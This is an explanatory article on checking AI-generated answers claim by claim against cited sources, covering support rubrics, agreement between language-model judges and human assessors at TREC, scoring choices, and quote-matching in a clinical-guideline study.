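# Using a language model to check answers claim by claim against source passages, and how to audit it

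## How a claim-by-claim check against sources works

Many question-answering systems built on language models cite web pages, articles or guidelines as support for what they write. In a claim-by-claim check, the checker splits the answer into separate claims, compares each one with the text cited for it, and decides whether that text supports the claim. People can do this by hand, but it is slow, so a second language model now often does it instead.

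A claim is a statement in an answer that someone can check against a source. It may be a whole sentence or part of one, depending on the system. The source passage is the text cited in the answer or given to the checker as evidence. A passage supports a claim when it states or entails the claim, so that nobody could consistently accept the passage and deny the claim. Researchers also call this relation faithfulness, grounding or attribution. A judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a passage supports a claim. Its decision is called a verdict, such as "fully supported" or "not supported". The rubric is the set of written definitions and tie-break rules for choosing a verdict.

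### Why a cited answer still needs checking

A working link shows only that the cited document exists. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI research agents had attached to answers about unsolved biomedical questions. Fewer than 1% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, a language-model judge found that 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, and a judge from a different model family put the share at 10.6%.

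The way models cite may be part of the explanation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model adds a citation does not always depend on which text the statement came from. Readers get little warning of this, since more citations make an answer look more credible whether or not they support it, according to research summarised in *Verified Misguidance* (2026).

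Estimates of how often citations fail vary widely, even for one product. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the summaries at the top of Google's search results into 98,020 claims and found 11.0% unsupported. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put health questions to the same product and estimated that about 43% of cited statements lacked support, after correcting for their grader's errors. They point out that their questions were harder and their grader was of a different kind. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes the general point that such a rate can't be interpreted without knowing the verifier and protocol that produced it.

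### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a claim is a different question from whether the claim is true. One of the agents in Jeong's audit reported that a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial, but it cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

A claim can also be supported by a source and still be false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a generated biography that credited a film with winning its director "various" debut awards. Wikipedia contained a sentence making the same claim, but also a table that correctly listed only one award. A checker given only the sentence would have to call the false claim supported.

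Agnoli and colleagues also found, across thousands of AI Overviews, that support from cited pages was almost unrelated to answer quality. They graded each overview twice, once for support from its cited pages and once against criteria that physicians had written for the question. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% against 39.2% of the available points). For short, single-turn questions alone, the researchers found a weak correlation of 0.06. They suggest that the model may draw more on what it learned in training than on the pages it cites, though their data cannot show whether it does.

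A high support score is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, at least for answers of this kind. It measures how much of what the answer attributes to its sources can be found in them. Checking whether the claims are also true requires looking beyond the cited sources. The system in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates long research reports, first checks an important claim against its cited pages, then runs a limited search for other evidence if needed.

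### From an answer to a score

In an invented example, a user asks about the history of a bridge and receives this answer: "The bridge opened in 1932, was closed in 1998 because of cracks and reopened in 2003." The answer cites one passage: "The bridge opened in 1932 and was closed to lorries in 1998 after cracks were found."

The checker first splits the answer. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide the fact that some of it is sound and some is not, and this is a common situation: Min and colleagues found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for them in 2023. The bridge sentence yields three claims, each reworded to stand on its own:

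- The bridge opened in 1932.
- The bridge was closed in 1998 because of cracks.
- The bridge reopened in 2003.

Another checker might split the closure claim further, into a date and a cause, and get a different score. Checkers also have to decide which statements count as claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) included every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. VeriScore, a scoring method that *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes and speeds up, leaves out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experience.

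Next the checker pairs each claim with its passage. This is trivial in the bridge example, where every claim is checked against one short text. Real citations often lead to long pages, and a checker that reads only the opening of each will miss support further down. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* warns that this shortcut inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Some pages cannot be retrieved. Agnoli and colleagues set a statement aside as indeterminate if the readable pages did not support it and at least one other cited page was missing, which removed 10.9% of all statements from the count. VeriScore instead ignores citations and searches the web for evidence on each claim. "Unsupported" then means that the search found no suitable evidence, so a reader learns little about the citations in the answer.

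*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-level support rubric used at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology. A passage gives full support if it backs all of the information in the statement, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support if it backs none.

By those definitions, the passage fully supports the opening claim and partially supports the closure claim. It confirms the year and a closure of some kind, but the bridge closed only to lorries, and "after cracks were found" gives the order of events, leaving the reader to infer the cause. Many people would find that inference reasonable, so a good rubric includes a rule about it. The passage neither supports nor contradicts the reopening claim, since it contains nothing about 2003 and a bridge closed to lorries in 1998 may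 well have reopened to them five years later.

A claim that the bridge opened in 1942 would contradict the passage, but the three-level rubric has no separate verdict for contradictions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a fourth verdict, "contradicted", for their study of clinical answers. This helps whoever repairs the answer, because a missing source and a misreported one need different fixes.

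The checker records each verdict and then adds them up. The total depends on what partial support is worth:

| Claim | Verdict | Strict | Lenient | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bridge was closed in 1998 because of cracks | Partially supported | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The bridge reopened in 2003 | Not supported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1/3** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

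Strict counting gives credit only for full support, while lenient counting also gives full credit for partial support. Zhang and colleagues report both figures, and Thakur and colleagues give partial support half a point. The answer and verdicts are the same in every column, but the highest score is double the lowest.

The score also depends on whether uncited claims are counted. Suppose the answer had added, without a citation, that the bridge is 200 metres long. The strict score would still be 1/3 as a share of cited claims, but it would fall to 1/4 as a share of all claims. Thakur and colleagues calculate both kinds of score, which they call weighted precision and weighted recall, because a system could otherwise improve its score by citing only its safest sentences.

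### Code, model or person

Deterministic code compares strings of characters. It can confirm that "1932" occurs in the bridge passage and that "2003" does not. If a judge quotes "closed to lorries in 1998" as evidence, code can check that the passage contains those words, which is called a quote check. Code gives the same result every time and uses almost no compute, but it cannot assess meaning. For example, the false claim that the bridge opened in 1998 would pass a search for "opened" and "1998" because the passage contains both.

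A language-model judge can recognise that closing a bridge to lorries is not the same as closing it to all traffic, and that "after" is a weaker claim than "because of". Its verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt and on the underlying model. Knowledge from outside the passage may also affect them. A model trained on text about the bridge's history might accept the reopening claim even though the passage doesn't support it. Checking can also take a lot of computation and time. Rajendhran and colleagues calculated that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and roughly 100 seconds, for an average answer of 14 sentences. Trained verifiers do a similar job with less computation. They are models with fixed weights, trained only to classify whether a passage supports a claim.

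A human rater can settle all three bridge claims and can also decide what the rubric should say about "after" and "because of". Neither code nor a model can make that second decision for the user, because it is a choice of standard. Human raters are expensive, though; Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each short biography checked. Raters also make mistakes, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that some of these come from relying on memory instead of the passage.

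### Measuring a judge against people

To find out how good a judge is, researchers have people label some of the same claims and compare the results. Suppose human raters label 100 claims, counting partial support as unsupported, and a judge labels them too:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans find the claim supported | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Humans find the claim unsupported | 9 | 21 | 30 |
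| **Total** | **72** | **28** | **100** |

Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, here 63 of 70, or 90%. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects, here 21 of 30, or 70%. Both measures assume the human labels are correct. This judge is better at recognising supported claims than at catching unsupported ones, a difference that isn't visible in its overall agreement with the raters (84 of 100 claims).

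Cohen's kappa treats the judge and the humans as two raters of equal standing, and asks how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. If each had handed out labels at random in the proportions shown, both would have accepted a claim 50.4% of the time (0.70 × 0.72) and both would have rejected it 8.4% of the time (0.30 × 0.28), for a chance agreement of 58.8%. Kappa divides the agreement gained over chance by the most that anyone could gain:

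κ = (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because supported claims are often the majority. A judge that accepted every claim would agree with these raters 70% of the time and have a sensitivity of 100%, but its specificity and kappa would both be zero.

The judge in the table marked 72% of claims as supported, and the human raters marked 70%. The totals nearly match because the seven supported claims the judge rejected almost offset the nine unsupported ones it accepted. A judge can therefore produce a plausible total even when many of its verdicts are wrong. A judge is lenient if it gives claims more credit than human raters do, and strict if it gives less.

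### Where the method came from

The early work now matters mainly for its definitions, since the systems it measured are long out of date. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) wrote guidelines for human raters based on whether an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s", where P is a passage and s is a statement. Raters first saw the statement without its source and reported whether they could understand it, because raters who could see the source tended to fill gaps in a vague statement. Those who understood the statement then saw the passage and answered yes or no on whether it supported everything in the statement. They were to answer no if even one detail was slightly altered. The guidelines leave it to other measures to assess whether the statement is true and how good the source is.

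In 2023, Liu and colleagues applied this test to four commercial search engines that wrote their own answers, and found that only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported. They asked raters to judge whether each individual citation gave full, partial or no support, and TREC later adopted much the same scale. Min and colleagues objected that partial support is subjective, so raters may disagree about it. They broke text into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and gave each fact a yes-or-no verdict against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. A text's FActScore is the share of its facts that the source supports.

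They also automated the verdicts by retrieving passages and prompting a language model with the fact and the question "True or False?". Their best estimators came within two percentage points of the human score. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a method built on a smaller model, but most of its errors were unsupported facts it accepted, so it tended to overstate the score. The other method made more errors, but they largely cancelled out.

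Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the citation check in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, used a trained verifier that reads the cited passages together and returns 1 if they entail the sentence and 0 if they do not. Its agreement with human raters reached a kappa of 0.698 on whether a sentence was fully supported, and a lower 0.525 on whether each individual citation was relevant. Gao and colleagues trace part of the shortfall to partial support, which their verifier could not detect.

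## Language-model judges against human assessors at TREC

In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model writes a cited answer from the passages it finds. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the same sentences and passages, so Thakur and colleagues could compare human and model verdicts on a large scale.

### The 2024 evaluation

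The systems answered questions from Bing's search logs, mostly broad ones without a single short answer. They had to divide each answer into sentences, which were the claims in this evaluation, and cite passages from a collection of about 113.5 million. Human assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sponsors TREC, labelled 10,907 sentence-passage pairs from 45 submissions on 36 questions, which TREC calls topics.

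A system could cite up to 20 passages for one sentence. There wasn't enough budget for the assessors to read them all, so they and GPT-4o checked only the first. A sentence could therefore lose credit even if its second citation fully supported it.

Verdicts followed TREC's three-level scale of full, partial and no support. Under the written definition of no support, the passage is "completely irrelevant", so it is unclear how to rate a passage that shares the sentence's topic but supports nothing in it.

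Each prompt gave GPT-4o one sentence and one passage. It included a warning that fluent answers can hide slight inaccuracies, a suggestion to check whether one could truthfully put "according to the citation" before the sentence, and an instruction to return a label with no explanation. The researchers also tried several passages per prompt, but had the impression that GPT-4o did better with one at a time. Without explanations, nobody could trace a disputed label to the words it was based on.

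With partial support worth half a point, weighted precision divides an answer's points by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. Thakur and colleagues give the example of an answer with three sentences. The first has a citation that partially supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none:

Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

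Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Precision is meant to penalise citing too much, and recall to penalise citing too little. But when only the first citation is checked, a system could add weak citations after a good one without losing precision. The two scores are also identical for any answer with a citation on every sentence.

### How often the verdicts matched

For 22 of the topics, the assessors worked without seeing any model output. They chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 pairs. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the study, also gives the full breakdown of verdicts. The percentages below are shares of all pairs, and the totals are counts.

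| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: none** | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 2,338 |
| **Human: partial** | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 1,652 |
| **Human: full** | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 2,752 |
| **GPT-4o total** | 1,211 | 2,421 | 3,110 | 6,742 |

In only 7.4% of the pairs did either GPT-4o or the assessor choose full support while the other chose none. In the other disagreements, one of them chose partial support. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 30.8% of pairs and the lower one in 13.2%, so it was more lenient than the assessors. Its labels average 0.64 points per pair, against 0.53 for the human labels.

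Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same table, is about 0.33. Other studies of citation support report much higher values. In *FACTUM* (2026), two people and a Llama model labeled 100 narrower judgments. The average kappa was 0.71 between the people and 0.68 between the model and the human labels. The texts and raters also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the narrower judgments alone.

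GPT-4o's results also depend on whether partial support counts as acceptance. If only full support counts, GPT-4o has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73%, based on the table. If partial support counts too, sensitivity rises to 93% but specificity falls to 39%, because GPT-4o found at least some support for six in ten of the sentences for which the assessors found none. These figures all depend on the human labels being correct, which the researchers went on to test.

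### Why the rankings agreed anyway

TREC exists largely to compare systems, so its organisers care whether two sets of labels rank the systems in the same order. They measure this with Kendall's tau (τ), which is the share of system pairs that both sets of labels put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal.

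On the from-scratch topics, tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings of systems was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.884 means that the two rankings put about 94% of system pairs in the same order. For scores on individual answers (one system on one topic), tau was only 0.47 for precision and 0.539 for recall.

Averaging accounts for much of the difference. A system's overall score in these topics averages about 150 labels, while the score for a single answer averages about seven. Over 150 labels, many errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors in the same direction remain, but they don't change the ranking if they affect every system equally. For example, if human labels give two systems 0.70 and 0.50, and a lenient judge adds 0.10 to both, the ranking stays the same. It changes only if the judge's errors raise the weaker system's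 score, relative to the stronger one's, by more than the gap between them.

A high tau is therefore easiest to get when the systems differ widely. It does not guarantee that the scores are right, or that a reader can trust the verdict on a particular sentence. Research on relevance labels, which record whether a document is useful for a query, shows a similar pattern. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which models and people differed on individual documents but ranked search systems similarly on three measures, though not on two others, precision and recall for the top ten results.

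### Showing assessors the judge's label

For the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label and could keep it or change it. Their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly on 72% of 4,165 pairs. The assessors labeled 1,812 pairs as full support, 1,076 as partial support and 1,277 as no support, while GPT-4o labeled 2,045 as full support, 1,330 as partial support and 790 as no support.

The two conditions used different topics, so the rise from 56% to 72% may not be due to showing assessors GPT-4o's verdicts. The second group of topics may have contained easier sentences. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, the organisers would have had to collect labels for the same pairs both with and without them.

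The labels suggest that GPT-4o influenced the assessors somewhat. Cases in which GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose none fell from 15.1% of pairs to 8.5%. Cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none barely changed (5.9% and 6.3%). Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors tended to accept GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong.

Psychologists call this influence anchoring, where an initial piece of information pulls later decisions towards it. *The LLM Effect* (2024) discusses it as a risk for people who work from a model's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed it among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether experts would resist it better.

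Higher agreement on labels did not lead to higher agreement on system rankings. Tau across systems was lower for the topics where assessors saw the labels, at 0.792 for precision and 0.822 for recall, perhaps partly because there were fewer topics to average over. The track's organisers also ran a related experiment on relevance, and NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page lists conditions in which assessors learned that a model had rated a document "Related" or "Highly Relevant". Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that this help did not seem to bring results closer to those of fully manual assessment.

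In an audit, it is safer to hide the judge's verdicts from the human raters. Otherwise some of the agreement may come from raters copying the judge.

### Re-judging the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right when they disagreed. They sampled 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and asked an independent person to label them from scratch.

| The independent person agreed with | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
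|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The original assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

The assessors in the second column had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, but the independent person still agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them.

The sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had already disagreed, so these percentages are not accuracy rates. Whenever the third person agreed with GPT-4o, they necessarily disagreed with the assessor, which also explains why kappa between the two humans was so low (−0.03 for the from-scratch topics). The two humans would probably have agreed far more often on an ordinary mix of pairs, including easy ones.

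Such a sample can show which side another reader tends to take in a dispute. It cannot reveal errors that both sides made, because nobody re-read the pairs on which they had agreed. It also makes the gap between them look larger than it would be across all pairs. Disagreements made up 44% of the from-scratch pairs, so a 20-point lead within them amounts to a lead of about 9 points overall. (This is a rough figure, because the researchers drew the same number of pairs from each topic.)

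The independent person may also have had a different threshold. They rated half of the sample as fully supported, whereas GPT-4o rated about half as partially supported and the original assessors rated 47% as unsupported. A generous reader would tend to agree more with GPT-4o than with strict assessors, even if nobody had misread a passage. A larger panel of readers, also given some pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had agreed, would have helped separate mistakes from differences in strictness.

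The researchers also gave the sample to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, using the same prompt. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the from-scratch topics and 0.46 for the others, while its kappa with the original assessors was negative in both. The agreement between the two models may partly reflect shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automatic judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. In the TREC sample, both models chose partial support about half the time, so a shared tendency to choose the middle label could produce much of their agreement.

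### The mistakes on each side

Thakur and colleagues read some of the disputed pairs and found recurring errors. GPT-4o sometimes confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence and labeled the sentence fully supported when the passage supported only the beginning. It also labeled sentences partially supported when the passage shared their theme but supported none of their content, the case the rubric handles badly.

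Human assessors often missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One answer said Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked the claim as unsupported. Assessors also made the opposite error. One marked a sentence about Swift's relationship with Harry Styles as fully supported, although the researchers found no support for it in the passage. The assessor may have relied on memory.

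At least one other example is debatable. The sentence referred to "some partners" who had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, while the passage described one such partner. The researchers count GPT-4o's verdict of partial support as an error, but a strict reader could defend it because one partner is not "some partners". The rubric would need a rule about how far a sentence may generalise from its source, since more careful reading would not settle a case like this.

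### The 2025 tracks

TREC repeated the support evaluation in 2025 with longer, multi-part questions and a new judge, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the model's labels with those of NIST assessors on 17 questions. They report high rank correlations between systems' scores based on the two sets of labels, with more scatter on individual questions, and call the model a "reliable surrogate" for manual evaluation at the system level.

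The new judge, GPT-OSS, also gave higher scores than the human assessors, and the gap was larger for some systems than others. The best-supported run (TREC's word for a submission) had a weighted precision of 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from GPT-OSS. Another run had 0.49 from the assessors and 0.80 from GPT-OSS, and its rank by weighted recall was 17th under the assessors' judgements and 6th under GPT-OSS's.

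The human scores also show that answers can be well supported but incomplete. The run with the best-supported sentences ranked last among the 20 whose coverage of essential information assessors checked by hand. It fully covered only 6% of the essential points.

RAGTIME, another 2025 track, asked systems to write English reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. A sentence counted as supported only if each document it cited fully supported it on its own. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), the track needed 25,032 labels for sentence–document pairs, but assessors supplied only 17,071 because of an error in distributing the work. The organisers used GPT-5 mini to fill in the remaining 7,961, almost a third of the total.

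Lawrie and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already labelled. Its precision (the share of its "supported" verdicts that matched the human label) was 0.815, and its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.814. They say that agreement was similar when the organisers checked a small sample of the assessors' work, and they call for more investigation of how reliable the labels are.

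The precision figure may not hold for the missing pairs. If "balanced" means that half the sampled pairs were supported, the two figures imply a specificity of about 82%. If the error rates stayed the same but only 30% of pairs were supported, precision would drop to about 65%, because the model would have more unsupported pairs to accept by mistake.

To see how much the filled labels mattered, the organisers recalculated the scores twice, first treating every missing pair as supported and then treating every one as unsupported. For the share of supported sentences, the ranking based on GPT-5 mini's labels had a tau of 0.48 with the first version and 0.91 with the second. Lawrie and colleagues infer that the model was very strict. It clearly rejected most of the pairs it saw, but many of those may really have lacked support, and it is impossible to tell from these comparisons which explanation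 is right.

RAGTIME also tested the fully automatic support check in Auto-ARGUE, which used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The assessors could label reports of up to 2,000 characters, but labeling reports of up to 10,000 would have cost too much. On the short reports, tau between the automatic and the mostly human support scores was 0.663. Some large differences between systems appeared only in the automatic scores. For example, Auto-ARGUE gave two runs 0.96 and 0.77, while the mostly human labels gave them 0.56 and 0.55.

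### The dispute over replacing human assessors

Thakur and colleagues suggest that language models could replace human judges of support. The fullest argument about such a replacement concerns relevance labels from the same 2024 track. Upadhyay and colleagues studied those labels and concluded that UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to rate documents, "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform. Kendall's tau between the system rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and those based on manual labels was 0.89.

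Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the correlation but reject the conclusion. They point out that weak systems are easy to tell apart from good ones, which can raise tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the people and the model disagreed about which system was better in roughly a quarter of comparisons. Researchers need labels that rank these top systems reliably to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries.

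Clarke and Dietz's other main objection is circularity. Anyone who knows how the judge works can build a similar judge into a system and optimise for its scores. A team from Clarke's university deliberately did this by pooling documents from 15 preliminary searches and ordering them with GPT-4o. Its system ranked 5th by the automatic labels and 28th by the human ones. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels, and the two rankings of the top five were negatively correlated (tau −0.40).

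In the simulation, reordering with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems as measured by human judgments, so its labels contained useful information. The problem was using them both to build the systems and to grade them. When checking support, the equivalent would be a system that runs the judge on its own draft and deletes every sentence that fails. Readers might well get a better answer, but the judge's score would no longer be an independent measure of it.

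In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff of NIST argues that using a model's labels as the answer key limits the performance that can be measured, because no system can score better than the key. A new system that reads passages more accurately than the model loses points wherever the two disagree. Human labels impose a limit too, but Soboroff considers that acceptable because human performance is the goal. He nevertheless co-authored Upadhyay and colleagues' relevance study and the shorter account of the support study.

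The re-judging experiment partly answers Soboroff. An assessor's judgment is a poor standard for systems when the assessor has overlooked a line in the middle of a passage. Support also depends less than relevance on what a particular searcher needs, since judging it means comparing two texts that anyone can read. That weakens Clarke and Dietz's argument that only a person with a real information need can judge usefulness. The risk of circularity remains, and people still have to decide what counts as partial support under the rubric.

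Soboroff accepts that a model can be a useful judge if it has information that the systems it judges lack, such as human labels for the same topics. A 2025 TREC track on helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news took this approach. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt for one of the track's tasks included 40 examples labelled by assessors. The paper cites the rank correlation of about 0.8 from the 2024 support study as a precedent for its own results.

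In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, independently labeled 160 items from four collections of answers and sources. The paper concludes that such labels can serve as corroborating evidence only for the easiest collection, which consists of short factual answers.

Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Dietz and Ronak Pradeep, a co-author of the relevance and support studies, have since built a shared test. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic judges with new human labels from several tracks. The judges' verdicts are due before the human labels are public, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The organisers can also insert misleading passages to test whether a judge is easy to manipulate. Circularity remains a concern. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a paper on an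 entry in the 2026 track, lists "ensemble judging" in its title as one of the system's own components.

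## Matching quotes by code and judging support by model: clinical guideline answers

At TREC, GPT-4o returned labels without explanations, so anyone who doubted a verdict had to reread the passage. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked language models to attach a word-for-word quotation from the source to every claim, so that a clinician could verify an answer without opening another document. Code checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim.

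The researchers evaluated fourteen models from six companies. Most were good at copying text, but many were much worse at choosing text that supported everything claimed in their answers.

### The questions and the sources

The sources were four clinical practice guidelines, in which medical societies recommend care. Three came from the American Heart Association (AHA) and covered blood pressure, cholesterol and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. The fourth came from the American Diabetes Association. Zhang and colleagues sampled 74 subsections and had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions, three about each subsection: one asking for a fact, one about an invented patient, and one about how to discuss the topic with a patient. Two clinical professionals had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions written with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other suggested new wording for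 five.

Because each question came from a known subsection, the researchers could test the search step separately. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used short summaries to choose which sections to read, and in trial runs it found the right one for about 92% of questions. The researchers then fixed its selections so that all fourteen models would read the same text. Differences in their scores reflect how they wrote and quoted, not how well they searched.

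This is close to a best case, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the guidelines nearly always contained something to quote, whereas in real use the sources may not contain an answer.

Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every clinical claim with a marker. The marker contained a section's identifier and a short quotation from that section. Each sentence had to make sense with the marker removed, so the model had to state the claim outside the quotation.

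### One claim, stage by stage

In one answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure). The quotation it attached recommends counselling about "the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and gives the same reason for taking it.

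Code first strips out the markers, splits the answer into sentences and discards any shorter than 15 characters. DeepSeek V4 Flash then filters for claims, keeping sentences that make a complete, checkable clinical statement and dropping questions, transitions, common knowledge, fragments and statements that the guidelines contain no answer. The aspirin sentence passes. A claim in this study is therefore a whole sentence, even if it contains several facts.

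The filter can change what a score means. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 792 sentences, but only 345 counted as claims. It often put quoted evidence directly into its prose, so many sentences had little content of their own after code removed the markers.

Next, code checks citation coverage, which is the share of claims with a citation. Under the main rule, a citation marker covers only the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so its coverage was 49.6%. If a marker could cover up to five claims before it, stopping at the previous marker, coverage would rise to 86.3%. This looser rule credits the model for citations it did supply, but readers have to work out which quotation belongs to which sentence.

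Then comes the quote check. A quotation passes if it meets any of these conditions:

- **Exact:** it matches part of the cited section character for character.
- **Normalised:** it matches after code has put both texts in lower case, converted curly quotation marks and different dashes to plain ones, reduced each run of spaces to a single space, and removed reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
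- **Elided:** it contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around the ellipsis occur in the section in the same order. Code ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two pieces must remain.

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, 99.5% of them as exact matches. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, and an exact-match rule would have rejected about a third of those, because they matched only after normalisation of differences such as capital letters and dashes.

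The quoted words about aspirin appear in the full recommendation, which Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* reprints. But the quotation omits the start of the recommendation, which limits the advice to people with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy.

Finally, the judge (DeepSeek V4 Flash again) receives only the question, the claim and the quotations that passed the check. It must not use outside knowledge. It may use the question to work out who the claim is about, but not as evidence. For example, if the question describes a pregnant woman with hypertension, the judge does not mark the claim down if the quotation doesn't mention her condition.

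The rubric uses the same three levels as TREC's (full, partial and no support) and adds a fourth verdict, "contradicted". A claim has full support only if the quotations directly and explicitly support every point in it. It has no support if they address none of its points, even if they share its topic or some of its words. It is contradicted if they conflict with any of its points, even if they support the others. The judge assesses each claim three times and the majority verdict counts, with extra rounds to break ties.

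The aspirin claim is only partially supported, because the quotation doesn't mention 12 weeks. The detail is correct, though, as the AHA (2025) guideline twice mentions taking aspirin from 12 weeks of gestation in the text after its pregnancy recommendations. Claude Opus 5 could have quoted one of those passages as well. Without that second quotation, a clinician would have had to look up the starting date or take it on trust.

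A claim is certified if it passes every stage, meaning that it has at least one genuine quotation and its genuine quotations fully support it. The certified claim rate is the share of certified claims among all claims, while the strict support rate is their share among claims with a genuine quotation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge found 86 claims fully supported, which gives a strict support rate of 44.1% (of 195 claims) and a certified claim rate of 24.9% (of 345 claims).

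### What string matching gets wrong

A quote check can reject a faithful quotation if the source text isn't clean. In text copied from the PDF of the AHA's guideline, a line break splits "preeclampsia" into "pre-" and "eclampsia" in one sentence about starting aspirin at 12 weeks. If a model quoted that sentence with the word spelled normally, the quotation would fail an exact match. It would also fail after normalisation, because none of the steps that Zhang and colleagues list rejoins divided words.

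A valid legal quotation can leave out part of a provision, but a simple search for the whole string would label it a fabrication. *GRACE* (2026), which describes a set of questions and answers about Canadian law, reports that the model Nemotron often quoted this way, joining the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and skipping the text between them. The quote check in *GRACE* therefore accepts separate pieces if each occurs word for word in the act. It puts quotations with only some genuine pieces in a separate category, and the researchers removed questions that relied on those quotations.

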